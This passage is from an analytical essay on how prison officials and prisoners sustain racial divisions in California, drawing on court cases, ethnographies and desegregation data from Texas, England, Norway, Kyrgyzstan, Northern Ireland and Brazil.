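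Officers could also reinforce racial division while trying to help. On Goodman's first day at Central, a white man who had never been in prison said he didn't run with anyone and would be fine with a Black cellmate. When the officer paused, the man asked whether he had said something bad. The officer replied that it probably wasn't a good thing and offered to put him "with the Whites". The man agreed, and the officer warned him that the white prisoners would ask him a lot of questions.

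Goodman later saw dozens of white men describe themselves as unaffiliated without any trouble, so the official category can't have been the problem. He thinks the officer was most likely teaching a novice that a white prisoner should stick with other white prisoners and not admit he was willing to mix. The advice may well have been sound for one frightened man, but if officers give it to every newcomer who is willing to mix, none of those newcomers will discover how many of the others were willing too.

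The study covers only the first hours of a man's stay. Goodman did not interview the prisoners, so he can't say what they privately thought about race. He also did not follow them onto the yard, where other prisoners would have enforced the racial code. He took few notes in front of people and reconstructed most of the conversations afterwards. He chose the two centres for convenience, and their categories differed. Only Central, not South, allowed Asian and Native American prisoners to live with their own group.

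### *Johnson v. California*

Garrison Johnson, a Black prisoner, entered Folsom prison in 1987. Officials gave him a Black cellmate there and did the same each time they moved him to another prison. He sued in 1995, and the U.S. Supreme Court decided his case in *Johnson v. California* (2005).

The unwritten policy he challenged applied to two-man cells in reception centres, for up to 60 days after a man entered prison or transferred to a new one. The corrections department admitted that a prisoner's chance of getting a cellmate of another race was "pretty close" to zero. The department also separated prisoners within each race, keeping Japanese-Americans apart from Chinese-Americans and northern Hispanics apart from southern ones.

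Officials argued that, to prevent violence, they had to separate all arrivals by race until they knew which ones were dangerous. They named five major prison gangs (the Mexican Mafia, Nuestra Familia, the Black Guerilla Family, the Aryan Brotherhood and the Nazi Low Riders) and listed many incidents of racial violence. An associate warden testified that if staff ignored race in the first housing assignments, there would certainly be racial conflict in the cells and on the yard. The department also called its policy neutral, on the grounds that it segregated everyone equally.

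The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the claim of neutrality by five votes to three and held that judges must apply "strict scrutiny", which requires a government that classifies people by race to prove that the measure is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. The appeals court had used a more lenient test, which allows a prison rule if it is reasonably related to a legitimate aim of running the prison. Two of the dissenters, Clarence Thomas and Antonin Scalia, would have kept the lenient test and left such judgements to prison officials.

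The majority accepted that prison safety was a compelling interest but did not decide whether the policy was unlawful. It sent the case back for a lower court to apply the stricter test. The lower court never applied it, because the department reached a mediated agreement with Johnson within a year and promised to begin integrating the cells.

The justices also wrote that by insisting that men live only with their own race, officials might "breed further hostility among prisoners" and reinforce the divisions they were trying to manage. The court had some support for this. Former corrections officials from six other states believed that mixed cells reduced racial tension, the federal government claimed that integration had made its own prisons less violent, and the court cited research on a prison system that had mixed its cells. But none of this measured how California's policy had affected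 its prisoners, and the majority said only that this harm was possible.

John Paul Stevens dissented for the opposite reason from Thomas and Scalia, because he would have struck the policy down at once. He argued that officials had had years to justify it and had produced very little evidence. They had not shown what share of new arrivals belonged to racial gangs, or that violence between races was disproportionately common. Under the policy, two car thieves of different races could not share a cell, even if neither had any history of gangs or violence. Stevens also quoted an associate warden who had testified that Japanese and Chinese cellmates would kill each other, and suspected that such beliefs rested on stereotypes.

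Goodman's observations support that suspicion. Officers at Central had a single Asian category, and officers at South told a Filipino man to choose among the other races because they lacked the capacity to house Asians together. They would hardly have done so if men from different Asian groups were so dangerous to each other. Staff seem to have relaxed the rule when it was inconvenient or when a man had a gang's backing, but not when two men had no quarrel with each other.

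According to the Supreme Court, the yards, dining areas and other cells in California's prisons were "fully integrated", and after the first 60 days men could usually choose their own cellmates. This was true of the official rules, but a man's own group might hold him to account for choosing a cellmate of another race. The barber boxes were in a dormitory, where the policy on two-man cells did not apply. Much of the racial separation could therefore continue without any official order.

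### Locking down a whole race

Officials also used race to decide whom to confine after violence. In 2006 a group of prisoners attacked two guards at High Desert State Prison. In response, the warden confined the Black prisoners in one wing to their cells for 14 months, without outdoor exercise, rehabilitation programmes or prison jobs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California will end race-based punishment in state prisons* (2014).

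Robert Mitchell, one of the men confined, sued in 2008. His case eventually covered male prisoners throughout the state, since similar lockdowns had become common. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States of America* (2013), a legal filing supporting the prisoners' position, quotes the state's own account of its policy that after an incident involving any race, "all inmates of that race are locked up". Staff divided prisoners into Black, White, Hispanic and Other. During lockdowns they put coloured signs outside the cells so officers could quickly see which men had to stay inside.

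One official testified that nothing indicated that Mitchell or 590 other Black prisoners had been involved in the incident that led to Mitchell's lockdown. Another said that locking down the whole Hispanic population was necessary at first, although it meant holding large numbers of men responsible "for the actions of a few".

They defended locking down one race as a compromise. Gangs in the general population were racial, they argued, and a fight might spread beyond the men who had started it, because a group might order every man of its race, gang member or not, to attack another race. Confining only the men staff had seen fighting would leave the others free to carry on, while confining everybody in the area would punish even more people who had done nothing.

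The argument is serious because prisoners outside a gang often did follow its orders, but it fits some lockdowns much better than others. The men at High Desert had attacked guards, so there was no rival race to keep them away from. Officials might still have feared that the attackers' associates would attack staff again, but that hardly explains why they needed 14 months to identify those associates.

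The U.S. Department of Justice argued that staff had alternatives that did not depend on race. They could keep better records of which men were dangerous and confine only those men. If they could not tell at first who had taken part, they could lock down the whole area while they investigated. The department also cited a 2010 appeals court decision in a similar case, in which California officials had offered no evidence for treating all Black prisoners as a threat after one or a few had committed an assault.

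The two sides settled in October 2014. Under the *Stipulated Settlement*, officials may lock down everyone in an affected area, or men they have individually assessed as a threat, but they may not impose or lift a lockdown by race or ethnicity. They may still restrict a gang's members and associates, but only if each man's file contains reliable, current evidence that he is one. If a lockdown lasts more than 14 days, the warden must start planning outdoor activity for the men affected. The state admitted no violation. A summary on the legal website PastPaperHero, *Mitchell v. Cate, 2:08–cv–01196–TLN–EFB (2016)*, reports that the court gave the agreement final approval.

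The kind of lockdown staff choose may affect how prisoners organise. A shot-caller has more to lose from a fight when staff confine his whole race than when they confine only the fighters. If staff confine everyone in the area, as the settlement allows, prisoners of every race lose their time outdoors. They might then blame the fighters or the staff, but their grievance no longer depends on their race.

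Judging by the incentives, locking down by race was the most likely of the three to strengthen racial leaders, because it made each man's daily life depend on how others of his race behaved, whether or not he knew them. Neither the settlement nor the Justice Department's filing measures whether gangs grew stronger where wardens used such lockdowns more often. A comparison would be difficult, because wardens presumably used them most where racial gangs were already strong.

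For 14 months at High Desert, the rules on exercise and work depended on a prisoner's race. Black and white prisoners there did not face the same hardship, so if they failed to unite, that would be weak evidence about whether shared hardship unites people.

### Whether officials made the divisions or followed them

California's officials consistently said they were separating groups that were already at war, and they had some good evidence. Prisoners founded the first gangs, and the lieutenant said it was prisoners who refused to share clippers. Officers at one prison told Goodman that white prisoners had recently started a riot and attacked Black prisoners because a white man was living among them. An officer at Central said the Bulldogs would not tolerate unaffiliated Hispanic men. These reports come from staff, who had reason to favor this explanation, but former prisoners also told Trammell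 about violence along racial lines. Given this evidence, assigning cells at random might have got somebody killed.

Some prisoners told an academic at King's College London that they were not racist when they came in, according to Pacific Standard's *The End to Race-Based Lockdowns in California Prisons*. They said that official policies, written and unwritten, and officers' expectations had led them to keep to their own race. This evidence is anecdotal, and few people will tell a researcher that they were racist all along, but it is consistent with what happened to the newcomer at Central who would have accepted a Black cellmate.

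Almost every other state and the federal government ran their prisons without a policy like California's, which suggests that blanket segregation was not necessary for running a prison. This evidence against the officials is weaker than it first appears, because many people thought California had some of the worst prison gangs in the country. Officials could cite those gangs as their reason for segregating prisoners, though critics could reply that segregation had helped make the gangs worse.

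Staff and prisoners may reinforce each other's sorting by race. An officer who has seen racial fights will sort new arrivals by race to prevent another. The new arrivals then join a racial group because they see that staff expect them to have one and may lock them up for what its members do, and that other prisoners will question them if they stay out. When the next fight starts, more of them are on one side or the other, which gives the officer more reason to think he was right to separate them. Neither the officer nor the new arrivals have to be racist for this to continue, although racism on either side would make it worse.

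Prisoners can keep sorting each other by race after officials stop doing so. California agreed to integrate its reception cells after *Johnson* and gave up race-based lockdowns in 2014, yet Skarbek still describes shot-callers meeting new men and bringing them into a group of their own race. If official rules alone had held the racial groups together, the groups should have weakened considerably once those rules changed. Prisoners evidently had their own reasons to keep the groups, such as protection and debt collection, even if official policy had helped make race the basis for organising them.

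## Where racial gangs form and where they do not

Researchers have compared California's prisons with how they used to be and with prisons elsewhere, because the history of one state cannot show whether its prisoners would have divided by race under other conditions.

### Two ways to compare prisons

One method is to follow a single prison system for decades and look for what changed shortly before gangs appeared, but many things usually changed at once. In California between 1950 and 1980, the prison population grew, its ethnic mix shifted, courts gave prisoners new rights, and street gangs multiplied.

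The other method, which political scientists call a "most similar systems" design, is to compare different systems at the same date, choosing ones that are as alike as possible. England and California share a legal tradition and many penal policies, so these can't explain why gangs run men's prisons in California but not in England. Skarbek used both methods in his 2016 article. He also compared extreme cases, barely supervised prisons in Brazil and Bolivia and well-staffed ones in Scandinavia, to test his idea that prisoners govern when officials don't.

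"I don't — and can't — do causal inference in this space," Skarbek told Asterisk. If ethics and money were no obstacle, he would randomly assign prisons different population sizes and ethnic mixes and see where gangs formed. Instead he compares about half a dozen prison systems, which he picked because they differed in features that matter in his theory, and he relies on other people's fieldwork in each. Several explanations will usually fit so few cases, so a comparison like this is better at finding exceptions to a theory than at confirming it.

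### California before and after its gangs

Around 1957, young Hispanic prisoners at Deuel Vocational Institution in Tracy formed the Mexican Mafia. Most of them came from Los Angeles, and some had belonged to street gangs there. They began by protecting each other but soon preyed on other prisoners, including Hispanic men from the farming towns further north. Those men formed Nuestra Familia in the 1960s to defend themselves. At San Quentin, white prisoners founded the Aryan Brotherhood, and George Jackson and other Black prisoners with revolutionary politics founded the Black Guerrilla Family.

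One of the bitterest early gang wars was between two Hispanic gangs, the Mexican Mafia and Nuestra Familia. The Aryan Brotherhood sided with the Mexican Mafia, and the Black Guerrilla Family with Nuestra Familia. Gangs that recruited from only one race could therefore work with another race against a shared enemy, but these alliances fought other prisoners, not the authorities.

Skarbek attributes the gangs' rise mainly to the growth of the prison system. California held a few thousand prisoners in the 1940s and more than 170,000 in 2006. It had four prisons in 1945 and 35 in 2015, so news of a man's reputation also had to reach more prisons.

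The timing fits this explanation less well than the totals suggest. By Skarbek's figures, California's prisons held fewer than 27,000 men in 1981, when the prison boom started and the Mexican Mafia was over twenty years old. Most of the growth therefore came too late to explain why prisoners founded gangs, but it may explain why gangs came to govern nearly all of them. The earlier rise from a few thousand prisoners to over 20,000 could have weakened the convict code and made prisoners want protection, and the boom could then have left them with no way to keep order except through gangs. This is plausible, but it doesn't establish how large a prison system has to be before its prisoners need gangs.

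Skarbek measures diversity by the chance that two prisoners picked at random belong to different ethnic groups. If the groups' shares of the population are *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, this chance is 1 − (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …). Four groups of equal size would give 0.75. For men in California's prisons, the figure was 0.69 in 2011. That was 23 percent higher than in 1951, when it must have been about 0.56. The prison population grew much more over the same period. Prisoners therefore kept the convict code at a time when two men who met on a yard were already about as likely as not to come from different groups.

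Because Skarbek can't run the experiment, he helped build an agent-based model, a computer simulation in which many simulated individuals follow simple rules. Each simulated prisoner meets others he can't avoid and can cooperate with them or cheat. A prisoner always does better by cheating, although two who cooperate do better than two who cheat. Some prisoners may take account of a visible group marker or punish people who break the norms. The researchers made the simulated population 14 times larger and 30 percent more diverse, matching the changes in California's prison population between 1951 and 2016, and cooperation fell dramatically. Under the model's rules, these two changes are enough to break down a code. But a simulation driven by population figures can't show how much court rulings, drugs or the conduct of guards contributed in the real prisons.

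The sociologist Robert Weide attributes California's gangs mainly to the conduct of guards and administrators. In *The Invisible Hand of the State*, Weide (2020) uses interviews, earlier histories and the corrections department's annual reports to argue that staff repeatedly created the circumstances in which the gangs formed, and that staff provoked conflicts between them. He agrees with Goodman that sorting prisoners by race helps to keep racial factions going, but he does not think it is the main reason they exist.

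Weide's account has one advantage over Skarbek's, since guards can set prisoners against each other in a prison of any size. But California had prison guards for a century before it had prison gangs, and those earlier guards were presumably not all fair-minded. To explain why gangs formed when they did, Weide would need to show that staff began doing something new in the 1950s and 1960s.

### Prisons that gangs do not run

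Skarbek found no equivalent of the racial gangs in California's men's prisons in men's prisons in England, women's prisons in California, or prisons in Scandinavia. The figures in the table come from his article and from Skarbek and Michaluk's summary of it for a general audience. The average for women is the 5,400 held in 2015 divided by three, the number of main women's prisons in California.

| System | Average prisoners per prison | Chance that two prisoners differ in ethnicity | How prisoners keep order |
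| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, men | About 3,500 | 0.69 | Racial groups under gang leaders |
| California, women | About 1,800 | 0.70 | Individual reputation and small "families" |
| England and Wales | 710 | 0.43 | Individual reputation |
| Norway | 88 | No overall figure | Ostracism and sharing |

The English evidence comes mainly from the sociologist Coretta Phillips, who spent 1,079 hours in Maidstone prison and Rochester Young Offenders' Institution and interviewed 110 prisoners. They denied that gangs ran either place. A man's standing depended on his crime, his sentence, his physical strength and his success in the underground economy, where everyone traded for himself. One prisoner said of fights between two men, "it's just a fight, that's all it is". Phillips studied only two prisons, each holding about 600 people and neither high-security, and gangs may have been more important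 elsewhere.

English officials also try to hold people near their homes, so, as Skarbek points out, even a man serving his first sentence may meet prisoners from his own neighbourhood or housing estate. They know how he behaved before he arrived, and he will have to live near some of them after his release. If he cheats in prison, he will still have that reputation when he goes home.

The women's prisons are the most useful comparison on race, because the women came from the same state as the men and were just as ethnically diverse. According to several studies Skarbek cites, the women did not segregate themselves by race at all, which suggests that racism outside prison is not enough to produce racial gangs inside. Many women instead joined small "families", in which one woman acted as mother or father to younger prisoners, teaching them the norms and disciplining them. A woman could leave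 her family, or be a cousin in another. This loose membership caused no problems, because nobody expected the families to answer for their members. The women also had no shot-callers and didn't demand to see a newcomer's papers.

Women are less violent than men outside prison, but figures for England and Wales analysed by the sociologist Diego Gambetta show women prisoners assaulting each other twice as often as men do. Less violence therefore probably doesn't explain why women don't form gangs, and frequent violence evidently doesn't force prisoners to form them. Staff might have treated the women differently, though. The lawsuit that ended race-based lockdowns covered only male prisoners, and if officials rarely confined women by race, the women had one less reason to care what others of their race were doing.

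Norwegian prisons differ from California's in almost every respect that might matter. They are small, with about one member of staff for each prisoner, and officers train for two years on full pay. A study of drug use at Kollen, a Norwegian prison, shows how prisoners can do without debts or gangs. Staff treated many prisoners with buprenorphine, an opioid. Staff broke up the tablets and watched them dissolve under the men's tongues, but prisoners still smuggled some pieces out and shared them. Anyone who received drugs had to give some back later. The supply was steady, everybody had the same drug, and the men lived in units of 20 to 30, so they could easily see who failed to give drugs back. Many also knew each other from the same city, and all were ethnic Norwegians.

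Because Kollen combines so many advantages, it can't show which of them prisoners need to do without gangs. It does suggest that population size is only part of the explanation. If the men had had to buy their drugs from a dealer, some would have fallen into debt, and the dealer might have needed someone to collect it, even in a unit of thirty.

American states with fewer prisoners are a closer comparison for California. Skarbek visited South Carolina's prisons and said they had no dominant gangs like California's, were less segregated by race and had a social order much like the old convict code. One scholar's visits are weak evidence about a whole state, and the April 2018 riot at Lee Correctional Institution in South Carolina is a serious counterexample. Prisoners there killed seven others in violence that officials attributed to rival gangs fighting over territory and contraband. The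 riot doesn't refute his point about segregation, because a system may have dangerous gangs without having a racial group for every prisoner, but it makes the contrast between large and small states less clear.

Population size doesn't explain these cases well, whether it is measured by prison or by system. If the size of each prison matters, California's women should be more likely to have gangs than English men, because the average women's prison in California holds more people than the largest prison in England. If the size of the whole system matters, England and Wales, with almost 86,000 prisoners, should have more powerful gangs than California had in 1981, when it held less than a third as many men. Skarbek calls prison size "sort of a proxy" for how easily prisoners can learn each other's reputations, and that ease seems to be a better explanation than size itself. English prisoners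 know people from home, and California has so few women's prisons that a woman who returns to one is likely to meet prisoners who remember her.

### Texas after *Ruiz v. Estelle*

Texas supports a different explanation, that gangs take over when officials suddenly lose their usual means of control. Until the early 1980s, the state employed very few guards for its size and relied on "building tenders", prisoners who kept order in the cell blocks in return for privileges. They informed on other prisoners and often beat them. In *Ruiz v. Estelle* (1980), a federal judge held that conditions in Texas prisons were unconstitutional and ordered extensive reforms, and the state later agreed to stop using building tenders.

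In *Judicial Reform and Prisoner Control*, Marquart (1985) used participant observation and disciplinary records to study one penitentiary before, during and after the reforms. He found that violence among prisoners and between prisoners and guards rose to new levels after the court order. Across the state, prisoners killed 52 fellow prisoners in 1984 and 1985. Gangs did much of the killing, especially the Texas Syndicate and a Texan gang that also called itself the Mexican Mafia.

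Before Skarbek, some researchers had argued that gangs took control when new legal rights made officials less oppressive. Texas seems to support them, because the worst violence there came only after officials lost the building tenders. The state's prison population had roughly doubled during the 1970s, so if growth was the main cause, it should already have ruined reputations. The Texas case also resembles what Sykes saw in New Jersey, where officials took back power from the prisoners who had kept others calm.

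But growth and the court order may have worked together. Building tenders may have controlled a population that had grown too large to govern itself informally, so the effects of growth appeared only after the tenders were removed. This would also fit governance theory, because the tenders enforced order for officials, and removing them without enough trained guards to replace them left prisoners with less official protection. On this reading, the mistake was the failure to replace the tenders adequately, which does not mean that Texas should have kept a system in which officials let some prisoners beat others.

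More recent evidence from Texas also suggests that gangs don't keep whatever power they gain. For a study published in 2019, the criminologists David Pyrooz and Scott Decker interviewed about 800 men who were about to leave Texas prisons, roughly half of them gang members. The men described gangs as influential, but with less control over daily life than accounts of California would suggest. The survey reached far more prisoners than most prison ethnographies do, and it included men outside gangs, who have less reason to exaggerate the gangs' power. Its only evidence of how powerful the gangs were in the 1980s is what people remember. Weide objects to Pyrooz and Decker's approach, which he groups with research that treats gangs as inherently violent and neglects what staff do to produce them.

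### Why some systems have one gang and others have several

Governance theory is better at explaining why prisoners might want gangs than how many gangs will form. A single gang could in principle settle every quarrel and collect every debt, and a large gang can protect people more efficiently than several small ones. *Self-governing prisons* (Butler, Slade and Dias, 2018) compares the prison systems of Kyrgyzstan, Northern Ireland and the Brazilian state of São Paulo to examine why one group provides nearly all the protection in some systems while rival groups share that role in others.

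Kyrgyzstan has about 10,000 prisoners, including Uzbeks, Russians and Kazakhs. The "thieves-in-law", a group that emerged in the Soviet camps, appoint leaders in every prison, run informal courts and manage a common fund. Men of any ethnicity can join. Members identify each other by tattoos and strictly police who wears them. A man may not dare to copy a tattoo if the group punishes impostors, which weakens the argument that prisoners need race as a marker because tattoos can be copied.

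The absence of ethnic factions is striking because Kyrgyz and Uzbeks have fought in serious riots outside the prisons. Butler and colleagues suggest that the thieves ignore ethnicity to keep such conflicts out. They also mention the Soviet legacy of communal living. Prisoners sleep in large dormitories, so news travels quickly, and most prisons have no separate wings for keeping rival groups apart. The government spends only about $1,000 a year on each prisoner, so the men depend on each other for food and repairs, whatever their ethnicity.

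Northern Ireland also held prisoners in dormitories, but they stayed divided. Its prison population rose from 617 in 1969 to 2,517 in 1974 as the conflict worsened between those who wanted a united Ireland and those who wanted to remain in the United Kingdom. At Long Kesh, a disused airfield, officials put the paramilitary groups in separate compounds of up to 90 men and let each group govern itself. Nearly everyone was white, and the men divided by politics and religion.

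Northern Ireland had powerful prisoner groups even though all its prisoners in 1974 would have fitted into one average men's prison in California. This is difficult to explain if prisoners need such groups only when there are too many people to know. The groups arrived from outside with leaders, rules and enemies, so they did not have to grow out of prisoners' need for order. Officials then reinforced the division by housing the groups separately. They tried to end the separation in 1976, but paramilitary prisoners resisted, and in 2003 the government housed them apart again against the advice of prison officials.

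Butler and colleagues conclude that imported loyalties and the prison environment both affect whether a prison has one gang or several. This is convincing for Northern Ireland, where prisoners kept the affiliations they had outside. The argument is looser for Kyrgyzstan, where they treat a Soviet habit of collective living as the imported influence that mattered and ethnic hostility as one that didn't. If researchers can choose afterwards which outside influence mattered, an explanation based on imported influences will fit almost any case. Butler and colleagues chose the three prison systems because they already studied them, and they say they can't establish causes with much confidence.

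### One gang for most of São Paulo

The Primeiro Comando da Capital, or First Command of the Capital, is the clearest example of a gang that united prisoners. Prisoners founded it in 1993, the year after police killed 111 men while putting down a riot at Carandiru prison in the city of São Paulo. São Paulo state now has close to 240,000 prisoners. Guards are largely absent from daily life, so prisoners settle their own disputes.

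The gang presented itself as the defender of everyone in prison. Its statute requires members to struggle for "peace, justice, liberty, equality, and unity", and its leaders stress the hardships all prisoners share. The gang drew on the example of Ilha Grande, an island near Rio de Janeiro where the military government held political prisoners with ordinary criminals in the 1970s. The political prisoners taught the others to organise. According to deprivation theory, shared hardship should unite prisoners, and in São Paulo the gang deliberately used that hardship to unite them.

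Prisoners in São Paulo may have found it easier to unite across race than prisoners in California did. According to Skarbek, two randomly chosen Brazilian prisoners had a 49 percent chance of belonging to different racial groups in 2012, compared with 69 percent for men in California. São Paulo's officials also didn't segregate prisoners by race, so a prisoner seldom had to choose a racial group before he met the gang.

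In February 2001, after officials transferred some of the gang's leaders, prisoners used mobile phones to coordinate rebellions in 29 prisons across the state on the same day. When officials moved leaders again in May 2006, prisoners revolted in more than 70 prisons while members outside attacked police and burned buses. Hundreds of people died within days, many of them civilians whom police killed in response. Racially divided gangs in California had never organised a revolt on this scale.

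Both revolts followed transfers of leaders, so they don't show that most participants were rebelling over shared conditions. Men may have joined because they agreed with the gang, feared it, or both. Lessing (2017), in *Counterproductive punishment*, explains why the gang's threats also reach people outside prison. A criminal who expects to return to prison has good reason to obey those who will control his life there, so harsher sentencing can give a prison gang more power on the street. The gang can then order or restrain violence to pressure the government. The Small Arms Survey (2010) adds that rising imprisonment gives such gangs more people to recruit, and that they can draw political support from prisoners as a whole.

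Killings inside São Paulo's prisons fell substantially after the gang consolidated its control in 2006. The gang banned knives, replaced many executions with graduated punishments, and held "debates", informal trials at which both sides could call witnesses. Butler and colleagues credit this system with much of the decline. But the gang had been fighting rivals until it won, so killings would probably have fallen once the fighting stopped, even without fairer trials.

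Under the Primeiro Comando, there were no separate racial groups whose leaders had to agree. The gang encouraged men to think of themselves as prisoners facing the state, but it also decided who spoke for them, so their unity was not exactly a coalition of factions or a common prisoner identity. Butler and colleagues call the gang's way of building consensus arbitrary and authoritarian, but maintain that ordinary prisoners willingly helped to sustain it. Their evidence includes interviews with 40 former prisoners, though men who have lived under a gang may find it hard to tell whether they cooperated willingly or out of caution.

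The gang's appeals to unity did not end its wars with other organisations. As it expanded beyond São Paulo, its truce with the Comando Vermelho, which had grown out of Ilha Grande, collapsed in 2016. The following January, an ally of the Comando Vermelho killed dozens of prisoners in Manaus, many of them members of the Primeiro Comando, and Primeiro Comando members massacred prisoners in other northern prisons. More than a hundred prisoners died within weeks in this war between two gangs that each recruited men of every colour.

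## What happened when cells and classrooms were mixed

California officials defended racial separation mainly by predicting that mixing prisoners would lead to bloodshed. Texas officials had predicted much the same, but a court forced them to integrate their cells, and they had to keep records of the violence that followed.

### How Texas came to mix its cells

In 1972 Allen Lamar, a prisoner in Texas, sued the state prison system for discriminating against Black prisoners. The case, *Lamar v. Coffield*, led in 1977 to a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. Officials promised to assign cells without regard to race and to mix at least 70 percent of the two-man cells in each prison. But according to Prison Legal News' *Prison System Increases Cell Integration to Avoid Fines* (1991), only about 2 percent of the system's 11,000 two-man cells were mixed before July 1991, and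 staff followed prisoners' own preferences when assigning cells. The department gave in that year, under threat of heavy fines.

Many of the people who would have to live with the change opposed it. *First Available Cell*, by Trulson and Marquart, recounts that guards predicted severe racial violence. Prisoners of different races feared it too, so they joined together on the prison system's side to keep the races in separate cells.

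Under the new procedure, a committee first assessed each man's health, criminal experience, tendency to violence and similar matters. Staff then put him in the first available cell, starting on the top tier of a block, and tried the next one only if he was a bad match for the occupant on those criteria. Race didn't count, and nobody could ask for a particular cellmate. Staff could exempt a man from mixed cells if he was a confirmed member of a racial gang, had been in three racially motivated incidents in two years, or objected because someone of another race had seriously harmed him or his family outside prison. Threatening to attack a cellmate was not grounds for an exemption, and the judge warned that a prisoner who proved himself "both a bigot and violent" would face something much worse than an unwelcome cellmate.

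By 1999, 62 percent of double cells were mixed. This was below the target but close to the 65 percent that random pairing would have produced, since the prisoners that year were 44 percent Black, 30 percent white and 26 percent Hispanic. Exemptions therefore can't have kept many men in double cells from sharing with someone of another group by then, although this comparison leaves out the most violent prisoners, who lived alone.

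### Assaults between cellmates

James Marquart, who had earlier studied Texas prisons after *Ruiz*, analysed the results with Chad Trulson in *The Caged Melting Pot*. They used forms that staff filled in so that the court could monitor violence after the change. Staff recorded 35,579 incidents between prisoners from 1990 to 1999, including 6,459 between cellmates. Of the cellmate incidents, 3,382 involved men of different races and 3,077 involved men of the same race.

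The raw totals are misleading because the number of mixed cells kept growing. For each year, Trulson and Marquart therefore divided the number of assaults between cellmates of different races by the number of men in mixed cells, and did the same for same-race cells. In 1999, for example, there were 520 assaults among 29,610 men in mixed cells, or about 18 per 1,000. The table gives their rates from 1992 onwards, and those for 1991 are calculated from their counts.

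| Year | Men in mixed cells | Assaults per 1,000 men, mixed cells | Assaults per 1,000 men, same-race cells |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1991 | 6,468 | 21 | 15 |
| 1992 | 10,908 | 23 | 19 |
| 1993 | 17,688 | 15 | 17 |
| 1994 | 21,032 | 13 | 13 |
| 1995 | 25,162 | 16 | 18 |
| 1996 | 28,838 | 17 | 19 |
| 1997 | 29,114 | 17 | 19 |
| 1998 | 30,056 | 17 | 20 |
| 1999 | 29,610 | 18 | 21 |

In each of the seven years from 1993, men in mixed cells were no more likely to fight their cellmates than men in same-race cells, and in most years they were slightly less likely. Over the whole period, the rates work out at about 16 per 1,000 in mixed cells and 18 per 1,000 in same-race cells.

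Trulson and Marquart probably used the wrong population to calculate the 1991 assault rate in mixed cells. They describe the 1992 rate of 23 per 1,000 as three times the previous year's, which would put 1991 at about 8. But they count 136 assaults among 6,468 men in mixed cells in 1991, which is 21 per 1,000. Dividing 136 by the 17,868 men in same-race cells gives 7.6.

If so, mixed cells were more violent in two years, not only in 1992 as they say, and the sudden jump in 1992 nearly disappears. They attribute that jump to mistakes in matching cellmates during the rush to reclassify thousands of prisoners. Haste could still explain why mixed cells did worse in both years, but so could the strain of living with someone of another race for the first time. The error doesn't affect the results from 1993 onwards.

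Even the rate of 21 is doubtful, because large-scale mixing started only in the second half of 1991. If the 6,468 men were those in mixed cells late in 1991, far fewer had lived in them for most of the year, and the true rate was higher. In 1990, staff classified 17 percent of cellmate assaults as between men of different races, though only about 2 percent of cells were mixed. Either those cells were extraordinarily violent or the early records are unreliable.

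Staff judged that about 10 percent of assaults between cellmates of different races (333 of 3,382) were racially motivated. Between 1992 and 1999, such assaults fell from about 5 to just under 1 per 1,000 men in mixed cells. Prison officials told Trulson and Marquart that men mostly fought over television channels, theft or places in the meal queue. Outside the mixed cells, racially motivated incidents fell from 301 in 1991 to 62 in 1999, while the prison population more than doubled.

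An officer made these judgements about motive, and two other people reviewed them. Trulson and Marquart doubt that staff hid racial incidents, because the department had never wanted to mix the cells and more incidents would have helped its case. But by late 1991 its lawyers were publicly promising to make the policy work, which gave staff a reason to play down such incidents.

### Whether contact explains the calm

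Trulson and Marquart interpret their results through the contact hypothesis, proposed by the psychologist Gordon Allport in 1954, which holds that contact between groups can reduce prejudice, especially if members have equal status, cooperate towards common goals and have the support of the authorities. They think a shared cell comes close to meeting these conditions, because neither man officially outranks the other, the two cannot avoid each other, and the department had finally committed itself to mixing.

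Meredith Sadin, Amy Lerman and Ben Fils, who studied college classes in a California prison, say that ordinary prison life regularly violates all of Allport's conditions. On cooperation, their view seems more convincing than Trulson and Marquart's. Trulson and Marquart say there was cooperation because staff matched compatible men and prisoners had to make the best of a situation they couldn't change, but two men locked in a cell have no joint task. Trulson and Marquart also admit that one cellmate often dominates the other. Since they measured assaults instead of attitudes, their results are equally consistent with cellmates who still dislike each other's race but have good reasons not to fight.

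Their study is better evidence about safety than about prejudice. In a companion paper, *Racial Desegregation and Violence in the Texas Prison System* (2002), Trulson and Marquart found that overall violence rose for about a year after desegregation and then declined. They credit the decline to better classification, less crowding, and isolation of the most dangerous men. Those changes affected both kinds of cell, so they don't undermine the comparison within each year. But they may be why Texas could mix its cells without a disaster, and a crowded system with nowhere to move violent men might do worse.

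The exemption for gang members matters more for explaining why prisoners divide. Marquart told The Christian Science Monitor (*Riot shows difficulty of desegregating California prisons*) that officials wouldn't put even a suspected gang member in a mixed cell. The Texas results therefore show that most prisoners could live with a man of another race, but not that the men who enforce racial codes could. The records also include only assaults that somebody reported or discovered. Staff kept the records to monitor mixing, so they probably watched mixed cells at least as closely as the others, but a frightened man in either kind of cell might have kept quiet.

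Prisoners of different races can share cells peacefully without being united. Trulson and Marquart suggest that forced mixing may have given prisoners a common enemy, and they mention evidence that prisoners' violence shifted from each other to staff at about the time desegregation started. That shift would look like the beginning of a common prisoner identity. But they doubt that mixing alone caused it, and we can't tell from an assault on an officer whether prisoners of other races supported it.

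### California tries the same method

California copied the Texas method after its settlement with Garrison Johnson. The corrections department intended to mix cells in all 30 men's prisons by 2010, according to TSPN TV's *Mule Creek Prison To Enforce Desegregation* (2008). It started in October 2008 with Mule Creek and the Sierra Conservation Center, which it expected to be among the easiest to mix because they held many gang dropouts, elderly men and others who needed protection from fellow prisoners.

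Don Thompson reported in the 2009 Associated Press article *Calif. struggles to desegregate prison inmates* that hundreds of white and Hispanic prisoners at Sierra refused to work, eat or leave their cells for up to three days. Violations of prison rules rose fivefold. Like the Texas prisoners who had backed their prison system, these men defended racial separation alongside members of another race.

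Black, white and Hispanic prisoners at Sierra were willing to sleep in beds an arm's length apart, but not to share a bunk bed with a man of another race, which they regarded as a cell without walls. They would rather fight or risk a longer sentence. Gangs had threatened anyone who complied. "How can we comply if it puts our lives in danger?" asked Daniel Mabson, a Black prisoner, while talking to a white prisoner on the next bunk. Sierra's mental health director thought the resistance was more about power than race, because gangs controlled contraband and decided who ran each housing unit.

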